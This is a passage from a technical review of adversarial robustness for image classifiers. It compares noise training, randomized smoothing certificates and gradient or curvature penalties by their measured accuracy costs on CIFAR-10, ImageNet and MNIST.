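Ordinary training leaves this useless sensitivity in place. Melamed and colleagues proved it for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, trained on data that lie exactly on a flat surface with $\ell$ directions at right angles to it. The data have no component in those directions, so training never changes the corresponding weights, which keep their random starting values. At any input on the surface that activates $k$ units, the gradient of the output in the off-surface directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

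$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

If half the units are active and 93% of the directions lie off the surface, as on CIFAR-10 with 216 main directions, this value is 0.48. They also proved that, when $\ell$ is large enough compared with $m$, a small off-surface change flips the label. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on the weights made the networks more robust to such changes.

Noise makes training change these weights. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyzes this for linear regression. Without noise, an off-surface weight stays at its starting value. With off-surface noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $N$ noisy examples, the best value is of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. The number of examples needed to bring the weight close to zero and the training time for deep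 linear networks both grow as $1/\sigma^2$ as the noise gets weaker. This is one reason to use strong noise even when the attacker's budget is small.

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) created off-surface directions by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but attacks that could change every pixel, including the inserted ones, by up to 8/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero. When the researchers reset the inserted pixels to their constants after the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack returned to 86.25%, so most of the damage came through pixels that carry no information about the class.

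The 86% figure overstates the network's robustness, however, because the attack didn't account for the reset. The ordinary network, which had no inserted pixels, was only 0.01% accurate under AutoAttack, so changes to the original pixels were enough to fool it. The experiment shows where the damage occurs when an attacker is given useless directions, but not how much of an ordinary network's weakness lies off the surface of natural images.

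*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a trained network's boundary stays very close to the image surface, and that adversarial changes move images mostly off this surface, at nearly right angles to it. Its tests on real images approximate the surface with an autoencoder, so how accurately they separate changes along the surface from changes off it depends on that approximation.

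Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, gave a similar reason for adding noise to other defences. They argued that a penalty applied only to training images constrains the network only on the surface where those images lie, and that noise extends the constraint to nearby inputs. On MNIST, they combined noise with a penalty on large scores. With a strong penalty and no noise, clean accuracy was 64.1% and robust accuracy was zero against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ raised these to 97.2% and about 76%. The robust accuracy was measured with 40-step PGD and may be too high, because shrinking the scores can mask gradients.

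Isotropic noise moves images along the surface as well as off it, and movement along the surface mixes neighbouring classes. Noise that moved images only off a flat surface would remove useless sensitivity without blurring the classes, but real image surfaces are curved. If a surface folds back so that two classes face each other across a gap, off-surface noise from one can land on the other. He and colleagues warn that uniform noise can then make the labels incompatible.

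Directions in which images vary little can still be useful. A CIFAR-10 pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.2, according to Gao and colleagues. The 2,856 minor directions together account for 5% of the variance, so each has a standard deviation of about 0.05 on average. The informative sharp feature in the linear example had the same standard deviation. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ would shrink a linear classifier's weight on such a direction to about 4% of its former value.

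## Measured accuracy cost of training with noise

An ordinary network labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy falls to 77% for a network that trains with noise at σ = 0.25 and classifies each image by a vote over copies with the same level of noise. At σ = 1, it falls to 47%. Networks that also train on clean images and classify without the vote can keep nearly all of their accuracy, but they gain much less protection against attacks.

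### What the certified radius requires

Randomized smoothing gives the clearest record of the cost, because its certificate is a lower bound on robustness that does not depend on any attack. The certified radius from Cohen and colleagues is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

As before, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up under the noise. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

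Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the network calls 80% of the noisy copies "cat" and 15% "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.842$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.15) = -1.036$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (0.842 + 1.036) = 0.47 .$$

No change to the image shorter than 0.47 can stop "cat" from winning.

The proof looks for the network that would suffer most from an attack. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Of all classifiers that give the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift, its share for that label is

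$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With two classes, the label loses its majority when this share reaches one half, at $\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius, although a particular network may withstand larger perturbations.

With two classes and $p_A = 0.8$, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.42. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 increases the radius only if $p_A$ stays above 0.66. If $p_A$ drops to 0.6, the radius shrinks to 0.25.

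Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, took a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, so this procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

### Accuracy at each noise level

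Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and used that same level when taking a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. On CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) and certified the full test set. On ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, and certified 500 images.

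| Dataset | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | – | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57% | – | 46% | 37% | 29% |
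| ImageNet | 1 | 44% | – | 38% | 33% | 26% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ and do not mean that attacks of that length succeed.

Training with more noise is worth the lost accuracy only to someone who needs a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by one point. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 19 points and doesn't improve certified accuracy at radius 1. On ImageNet, the network trained with the least noise has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Only the network trained with σ = 1 has any certified accuracy beyond a radius of 1.9, and at radius 3 its certified accuracy is 12%.

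The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the data. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) repeated the experiment eight times on two datasets. As σ rose from 0.12 to 0.5, average clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 67.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.1% to 98.9% on MNIST. A digit is a large bright shape on a black background, so it stays visible under noise that would hide the textures and small parts in a photograph.

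The ImageNet figures are less certain. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 68.2% for the public version of the σ = 0.5 network on 500 images, 11 points above the 57% figure. The reason for the gap is unclear, since sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

These networks are also old designs, and a newer one may classify noisy images better and lose less accuracy at the same σ. But *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) still listed the loss of accuracy at higher σ among the method's main limitations, especially for uses such as medicine that need high accuracy.

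### Wrong answers and abstentions

In the table's clean accuracies, an abstention counts as a failure. The procedure abstains when it cannot establish that one label has more than half of the votes. If 45% of the copies are classified as "cat" and 20% as "dog", it abstains even though "cat" clearly leads.

Súkeník and colleagues separated abstentions from wrong answers. They did not name the dataset, but their accuracies closely match those Cohen and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10.

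| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points from the lowest noise level to the highest. Abstentions account for 25 of these points and wrong answers for 9. Under strong noise, the noisy copies of an image fall into more classes, so the votes spread out and fewer images have a majority label.

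A more lenient rule would recover some of these images, but probably fewer than half. Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule that abstains only when the votes for the top two labels are too close to separate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, with 100 noisy copies per image, the vote was right on 65% of images, wrong on 23% and undecided on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69%, wrong on 30% and undecided on 1%. The extra copies reduced abstentions by 11 points, adding 4 points of right answers and 7 points of wrong ones.

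If the same proportion held on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, a lenient rule would raise accuracy from 47% to about 58%. This is a rough guess, since the dataset, the noise level and the reason for abstaining all differ. Even if the network's top guess were right every time it abstained, accuracy would be 76%, 19 points below the ordinary network's.

The noise in the vote can lower accuracy even when the training stays the same. Nandy and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.5 and, for each image, ran the vote at whichever of eight noise levels gave the largest estimated radius. Clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 79.5% with the same weights. Their ordinary network scored 95.2%, so letting the vote use less noise recovered about half of the 33-point loss. Súkeník and colleagues showed that certificates are not generally valid when the noise level varies between inputs this way, but this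 does not affect the clean accuracy.

### The same vote with different training

Part of the remaining accuracy loss is avoidable, because other training methods do better under the same vote. Nandy and colleagues compared plain noise training on CIFAR-10 with SmoothAdv, which trains on noisy images that an attack has also altered, and with adversarial training without noise.

At σ = 0.5, a strong level of noise, one adversarially trained network labelled only 21.5% of noisy images correctly. Much of the error came from its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. Noise changes the signals, so the recorded averages no longer match them. When Nandy and colleagues recomputed the averages on noisy images and left the weights alone, accuracy on noisy images rose to 64.9%. An ordinary network reached only 22.0% after the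 same correction, so it lacked features that survive noise.

| Training, with a vote at σ = 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Noise and an attack with $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | 67.4% | 47.6% | 27.9% | 13.5% |
| Attack alone with $\ell_2$ budget 1, averages recomputed | 66.1% | 46.2% | 26.9% | 11.4% |

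Both alternatives are more accurate than noise training on clean images and certify more images at every radius shown. To the extent that certificates measure robustness, noise training therefore loses at least 5 more points of accuracy here than its level of robustness requires.

Without voting, the adversarially trained network in the last row labels 81.6% of clean images correctly. Nandy and colleagues proposed using the network's own label as the prediction and the vote only for the certificate. But the certificate guarantees the label that wins the vote. The network's own label can differ from that one, and an attack can change it without changing the vote's winner.

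The ImageNet comparison is less favourable to adversarial training. After the same correction, a network trained against an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 reached 50.2% clean accuracy under the vote, compared with 68.2% for a network trained with noise. The adversarially trained network certified more images only at radii of 1.5 and above. The two networks were trained for very different amounts of robustness, so this comparison is weak evidence about any extra loss of accuracy at small radii.

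### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Smoothing depends on the network's accuracy in noise, and the same accuracy is related to how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the case of a flat boundary, where the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that cross it fixes its distance from the image:

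$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts an adversarial example at a distance of 0.23.

"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" tested deep networks by measuring two quantities for each test image, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, the two quantities were related about as they would be if the decision boundary were flat. Noise training and adversarial training both increased both quantities, but noise training raised the noise level more, while adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary relation, with errors further away than its performance in noise would predict.

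The line can also greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the line predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that class succeeded at 0.189, and an attack for which any wrong label counted succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

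The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy images can typically be from an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given $\mu$, a flat boundary makes this typical distance as large as possible.

Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 that labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. By the theorem, half of the noisy copies of an image with a 22.5% error rate lie within 0.11 of an error. Increasing that distance to 0.5 would require lowering the error rate to about 0.04%. The theorem does not constrain the clean image, which may be further from an error than its noisy copies.

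A network can be robust to attacks without being robust to noise. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks, yet it labels only 78.2% of images correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. According to Ford and colleagues, the robust network appears to first convert each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones, so its decision boundary is far from flat.

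### Noise training without a vote

Ford and colleagues also measured the clean accuracy of networks trained with noise that then classify the image directly. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and drew a new σ for each image, uniformly between zero and an upper limit.

| Upper limit of σ in training | Accuracy on clean training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
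|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.5% | 75.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% |
| 0.6 | 86.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% |

The accuracy loss is much smaller than the one Cohen and colleagues reported, partly because many of the training images were nearly clean and the test images had no added noise. The noise reduced overfitting, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy from 15.6 to 12.2 points. But it also lowered accuracy on the training images by almost 7 points, more than the gap narrowed, so test accuracy still fell.

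The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10. On images with very light fog, the ordinary network scored 94.9%, about the same as on clean images. Training with noise up to 0.1 lowered the score to 91.5%, and training with noise up to 0.4 lowered it to 78.9%. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 86.8%.

Ford and colleagues attacked these networks with 100 steps of PGD. Noise training improved robustness moderately over the ordinary network, and adversarial training improved it more. The network trained with noise up to 0.4 was less robust than the adversarially trained network and also about 8 points less accurate on nearly clean images, which is further evidence that noise training causes an extra loss of accuracy.

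Reducing an image's contrast shrinks every difference between pixels, including those that identify the class. At the most severe setting, the ordinary network still labelled 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3%, but the networks trained with noise up to 0.1 and 0.4 labelled only 19.4% and 18.0% correctly. These results fit the account that noise training teaches a network to ignore differences that are small compared with the noise, since few larger differences remain in these images.

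### Adding noise to half of each batch

Clean accuracy need not fall if clean images make up enough of the training data. In *Increasing the Robustness of DNNs Against Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise levels they tried, σ = 0.5 worked best.

The goal was to withstand image corruption that occurs without an attacker, such as blur, snow and compression. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, training with noise raised accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the corruptions that are themselves noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

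The gains against attacks were much less useful. Rusak and colleagues attacked the networks with white-box methods, using PGD for $\ell_\infty$ and a separate method for $\ell_2$, and remeasured clean accuracy for this comparison.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% (budget 0.12) | 18.1% (budget 0.001) |
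| ImageNet, half noisy at σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 73.2% (budget 1.5) | 55.8% (budget 0.1) |
| MNIST, half noisy at σ = 0.5 | 99.3% | 89.2% | 73.6% |

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The common budget of 8/255 is 31 times as large. Since robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, it is at most 28.1% at 8/255 and probably close to zero. So on ImageNet the method avoids the loss of accuracy but doesn't defend against attacks at the usual budgets. The MNIST gains are more substantial, although the $\ell_\infty$ budget is a third of the usual one.

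This is probably because the network can treat clean and noisy images differently. Cohen and colleagues point out that, at moderately high σ, natural images and noisy images hardly overlap. A large network can learn to ignore fine detail when the noise is heavy and rely on it when there is none. The attacker starts from a clean image, where the network is still sensitive to fine detail. Making every training image noisy prevents this, but then the network is never trained on the kind of clean images it is tested on.

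Rusak and colleagues also tested whether a different noise distribution would help. They trained a second network to generate the most damaging noise it could while keeping each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours. Training against this noise raised robust accuracy on ImageNet to 50.1% for $\ell_2$ and 28.6% for $\ell_\infty$, only about one percentage point more than Gaussian noise did. The shape of the distribution therefore mattered little as long as the noise could not form a pattern suited to each image.

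Robustness to corruption and robustness to attacks can move in opposite directions. Ford and colleagues expected improving one to improve the other, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 76.3% to 80.9%. But on ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 29.1% for one network and from 45.0% to 35.0% for another. So higher accuracy on corrupted images after noise training is not evidence that a network resists attacks.

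### Where mild noise starts to hurt

On CIFAR-10, training with noise probably starts to lower clean accuracy somewhere between σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues tested each network at the fixed noise level used to train it. Accuracy was 96.0% at σ = 0.006, 95.5% at 0.0125, 94.8% at 0.025 and 90.4% at 0.075, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images. The noise-trained networks are probably at least as accurate on clean images as on noisy ones, so the weakest noise seems to do no harm and may help slightly. With training noise ranging up to σ = 0.1, accuracy on lightly fogged images fell by about 3 points.

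Noise gave no clear benefit on ImageNet at any level. Inception v3's test accuracy fell steadily as the upper limit on the noise rose, starting from the smallest limit, although the first drop of 0.4 points is small enough to be chance. On MNIST, half-noisy training at σ = 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or only 20 test images. Large datasets leave less overfitting for noise to reduce, which fits Koistinen and Holmstrom's finding that the best noise level falls as the training set grows.

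Accuracy on corrupted images starts to fall at a higher noise level. Training with noise up to 0.1 raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 76.3% to 81.2%, while noise up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%.

These turning points all come from convolutional networks trained around 2019 and may differ for newer architectures. Certifying 42% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 required σ = 0.25. That is at least two and a half times, and perhaps more than ten times, the noise level at which clean accuracy begins to fall.

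## Measured accuracy cost of gradient penalties, and why training can fail

A gradient penalty limits a classifier's slope directly, without noisy images, but a penalty strong enough to stop attacks still lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it lowered one modern network's clean accuracy from 84% to 78%, about the same loss as adversarial training caused. Another network's clean accuracy fell to 17% because training failed, and replacing one component of that network raised it to 60%.

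### Forms of the penalty

The earlier formulas for the rise in loss imply that a defender should penalise the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the $\ell_2$ norm against $\ell_2$ attacks.

For small budgets, this penalty is nearly the same thing as adversarial training, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Suppose that half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from the same images after a one-step attack of size $\varepsilon$. The average is

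$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \approx L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|,$$

with the norm that matches the attacker.

Many defences square the gradient norm instead. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman derive the squared form from an attacker who has no fixed limit on the size of the change $\delta$, but maximises the increase in loss minus $\|\delta\|^2/2a$. Moving a distance $r$ in the steepest direction gives $r\|\nabla_x L\| - r^2/2a$, which is largest at $r = a\|\nabla_x L\|$, where it equals $\tfrac{a}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|^2$. This attacker moves further where the loss is steeper, so the squared penalty falls mostly on the images with the steepest loss. An image with ten times the usual gradient norm adds a hundred times the usual penalty.

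One can also penalise the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that holds the input gradient of every class score in a separate row. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient is a single combination of these rows,

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top(p - y),$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Unlike a loss-gradient penalty, a penalty on $J$ does not fade as the network becomes confident. But it also restricts slopes that hardly affect the decision, such as those of very unlikely classes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared loss-gradient penalties with a penalty on the slopes of all the differences between scores. At high strengths, the loss-gradient penalties gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness.

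All these penalties make training slower, because double backpropagation has to differentiate through the calculation of the input gradient. In the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, this slightly more than doubled the time per training step, while one-step adversarial training nearly tripled it. Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation by measuring the slope over a short step $h$ along the gradient direction $u$:

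$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hu) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

One ordinary backpropagation finds $u$, and a second, with $u$ held fixed, finds how the right-hand side changes with the weights. With this approximation, training an ImageNet network on four ordinary graphics cards took 33 hours, compared with 20 hours without a defence.

### How a network can have a small gradient and stay vulnerable

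A one-dimensional example shows when training can shrink the gradient penalty by scaling up the scores, without moving the decision boundary. Suppose the score gap between two classes rises from zero at the boundary with slope $k$, and an image lies at distance 1 on the correct side. The loss gradient at that image has length $k/(1+e^{k})$, which is 0.19 at $k = 0.5$, 0.28 at $k = 1.3$ and 0.03 at $k = 5$. In every case, an attacker must still move the image by 1 to reach the boundary. The gradient is small when the scores are either nearly flat or very steep.

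For an image at distance 1 on the wrong side, the length is $k/(1+e^{-k})$, which rises from 0.31 at $k = 0.5$ to 4.97 at $k = 5$. Steep scores therefore lower the total penalty only if the network labels almost all its training images correctly. Otherwise the mislabelled images contribute most of the total, and a strong penalty favours flat scores.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks gave higher probabilities than ordinary networks to the classes they did not predict, as one would expect from flatter scores. They found steep scores in another defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. On MNIST, the distilled network's loss gradients were so small that they rounded to zero, so the one-step attack returned the original images, but changes computed on other networks still fooled it.

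A bound from Finlay and Oberman shows why a small gradient alone does not guarantee robustness. If the correct score leads by $g$ and this lead never changes faster than $K$ per unit of distance, the nearest error is at least $g/K$ away. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both $g$ and $K$ by ten, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. Making the network less confident can also shrink both. The guaranteed distance grows only when $K$ falls relative to $g$.

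The gradient can also be small at the image and grow quickly nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated the effect for a loss that is locally quadratic. Let $c$ be the increase in loss that turns a correct label into a wrong one, $g$ now the length of the loss gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. The shortest successful change has a length of at least

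$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right),$$

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature.

If a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the loss must rise by $c = \log 2 - 0.105 = 0.588$ to reach the decision boundary. Without curvature, the shortest successful change has length $c/g$, so cutting the gradient norm $g$ from 1 to 0.1 lengthens it from 0.59 to 5.9. With curvature $\nu = 10$, the same cut lengthens it only from 0.26 to 0.33. Even if the gradient were zero, there would still be an adversarial example at a distance of $\sqrt{2c/\nu} = 0.34$.

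The assumption about direction is fairly realistic. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of strongest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The loss therefore tends to curve most along the direction an attacker follows.

Curvature is also a reason to raise the penalty's weight. In Finlay and Oberman's derivation, a curvature of at most $C$ adds up to $\tfrac12 Cr^2$ to the attacker's gain, and the weight on the squared gradient must grow from $a$ to

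$$\frac{a}{1-aC}.$$

If $aC = 0.5$, the required weight doubles. As $aC$ approaches 1, it grows without bound, so the defender has to reduce the curvature itself.

### Experiments from 2017 to 2019

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on letters in many fonts and on photographs of house numbers. At the strengths they selected, the penalty usually did not significantly change clean accuracy. The penalised networks generally did better than adversarially trained ones against one-step attacks built on other networks, once the changes exceeded 0.3 per pixel, the size used in adversarial training. Much stronger penalties produced networks whose output hardly responded to the input, so their accuracy was the same on clean and attacked images. These networks also learned more slowly.

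The researchers then used an attack to change MNIST digits until each network predicted a chosen target label, and asked 11 people which digits they saw. People saw the target digit in 16.4% of the images altered to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. Fooling the penalised network more often required making the image resemble another digit, which suggests some real robustness. The accuracy tests can't show how much, because they used only one-step attacks.

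Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explained why larger images need stronger penalties. Networks start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals the same size from layer to layer. Each of the $d$ coordinates of the input gradient is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{d}$. The damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a fixed budget is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. By this estimate, an ImageNet network starts out seven times as vulnerable as a CIFAR-10 network, since its inputs have 49 times as many coordinates.

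When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, the $\ell_1$ norm of the networks' gradients grew with $\sqrt{d}$ even after training. Adversarial training weakened this dependence, at first with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength that nearly removed the dependence. Copied pixels add no information, so a network should be able to ignore the differences between them without losing accuracy.

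They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using networks with six convolutional layers. Gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and PGD training all gave nearly the same accuracy at any given level of vulnerability, and the choice of $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm for the penalty made little difference. By this measure, the penalty reduces accuracy no more than adversarial training does. But the attacks changed each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255, where a first-order approximation is much more likely to hold than at 8/255.

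Two of their observations help explain why gradient penalties lower accuracy. Late in training, test accuracy rose by a final few points while the gradients grew considerably, so a penalty that prevents this growth also prevents that gain. The average gradient also shrank on training images during training but grew on test images. A defender who wants small gradients on new images must therefore penalise the training images more heavily than the gradients on those images alone would require.

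Finlay and Oberman measured the loss of accuracy at larger attack budgets. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the gradient's squared $\ell_1$ norm, then attacked 1,000 images with four methods and recorded the smallest change that fooled the network on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
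| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, and it took half the time. However, the network trained against attacks of 2/255 was more accurate and more robust than the one with $\lambda = 1$. The stronger penalty therefore lowered clean accuracy by nearly 3 additional points.

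The robust accuracies are probably too high in every row, because the attack seems to have been weak. It left an ordinary network with 29% accuracy at 2/255, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.2% at 4/255 with 20-step PGD. Stronger attacks could also change the ranking of the methods.

Penalising the squared $\ell_2$ norm lowered accuracy more. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 79.7% and increased the average $\ell_2$ length of the shortest successful attack from 0.63 to 0.81. The network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 2/255 had 93.8% clean accuracy and an average shortest attack length of 0.66, so it again did better on both measures than the penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

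On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. By this lenient measure, clean accuracy was 93.1% without a penalty, 92.3% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 89.7% at $\lambda = 1$. Across the same three settings, robust accuracy at 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 29.4% and then 47.2%. At 8/255, robust accuracy reached only 4.1% with the stronger penalty.

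Even the milder penalty lowered accuracy on both datasets. The evidence that mild penalties help comes from smaller problems, and larger datasets leave less overfitting for a penalty to reduce. Finlay and Oberman credit Drucker and Le Cun with first showing that the penalty improves generalisation, when networks and datasets were small. Koistinen and Holmstrom's results with 44 and 176 training points are indirect evidence, because weak noise acts like a weak gradient penalty.

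MNIST is too easy to show the loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tested a smoothing penalty that needs no derivatives with respect to the input. Clean accuracy was 99.53% with the penalty, 99.48% without it and 99.46% with 40-step adversarial training, a spread of seven test images. The penalty protected as well as adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks, but its accuracy was 35 points lower against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.15. The choice of norm can therefore matter a lot at large budgets, though it made little difference at the tiny budget that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used.

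### Penalising curvature as well

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the change in the gradient over a short step instead of the gradient itself:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The curvature penalty set $z$ to the sign pattern of the gradient, scaled to length 1, because the loss bends most in roughly that direction. Random vectors $z$ would penalize curvature in every direction. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were fine-tuned with the gradient-sign penalty for 20 passes through the data and then attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

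| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

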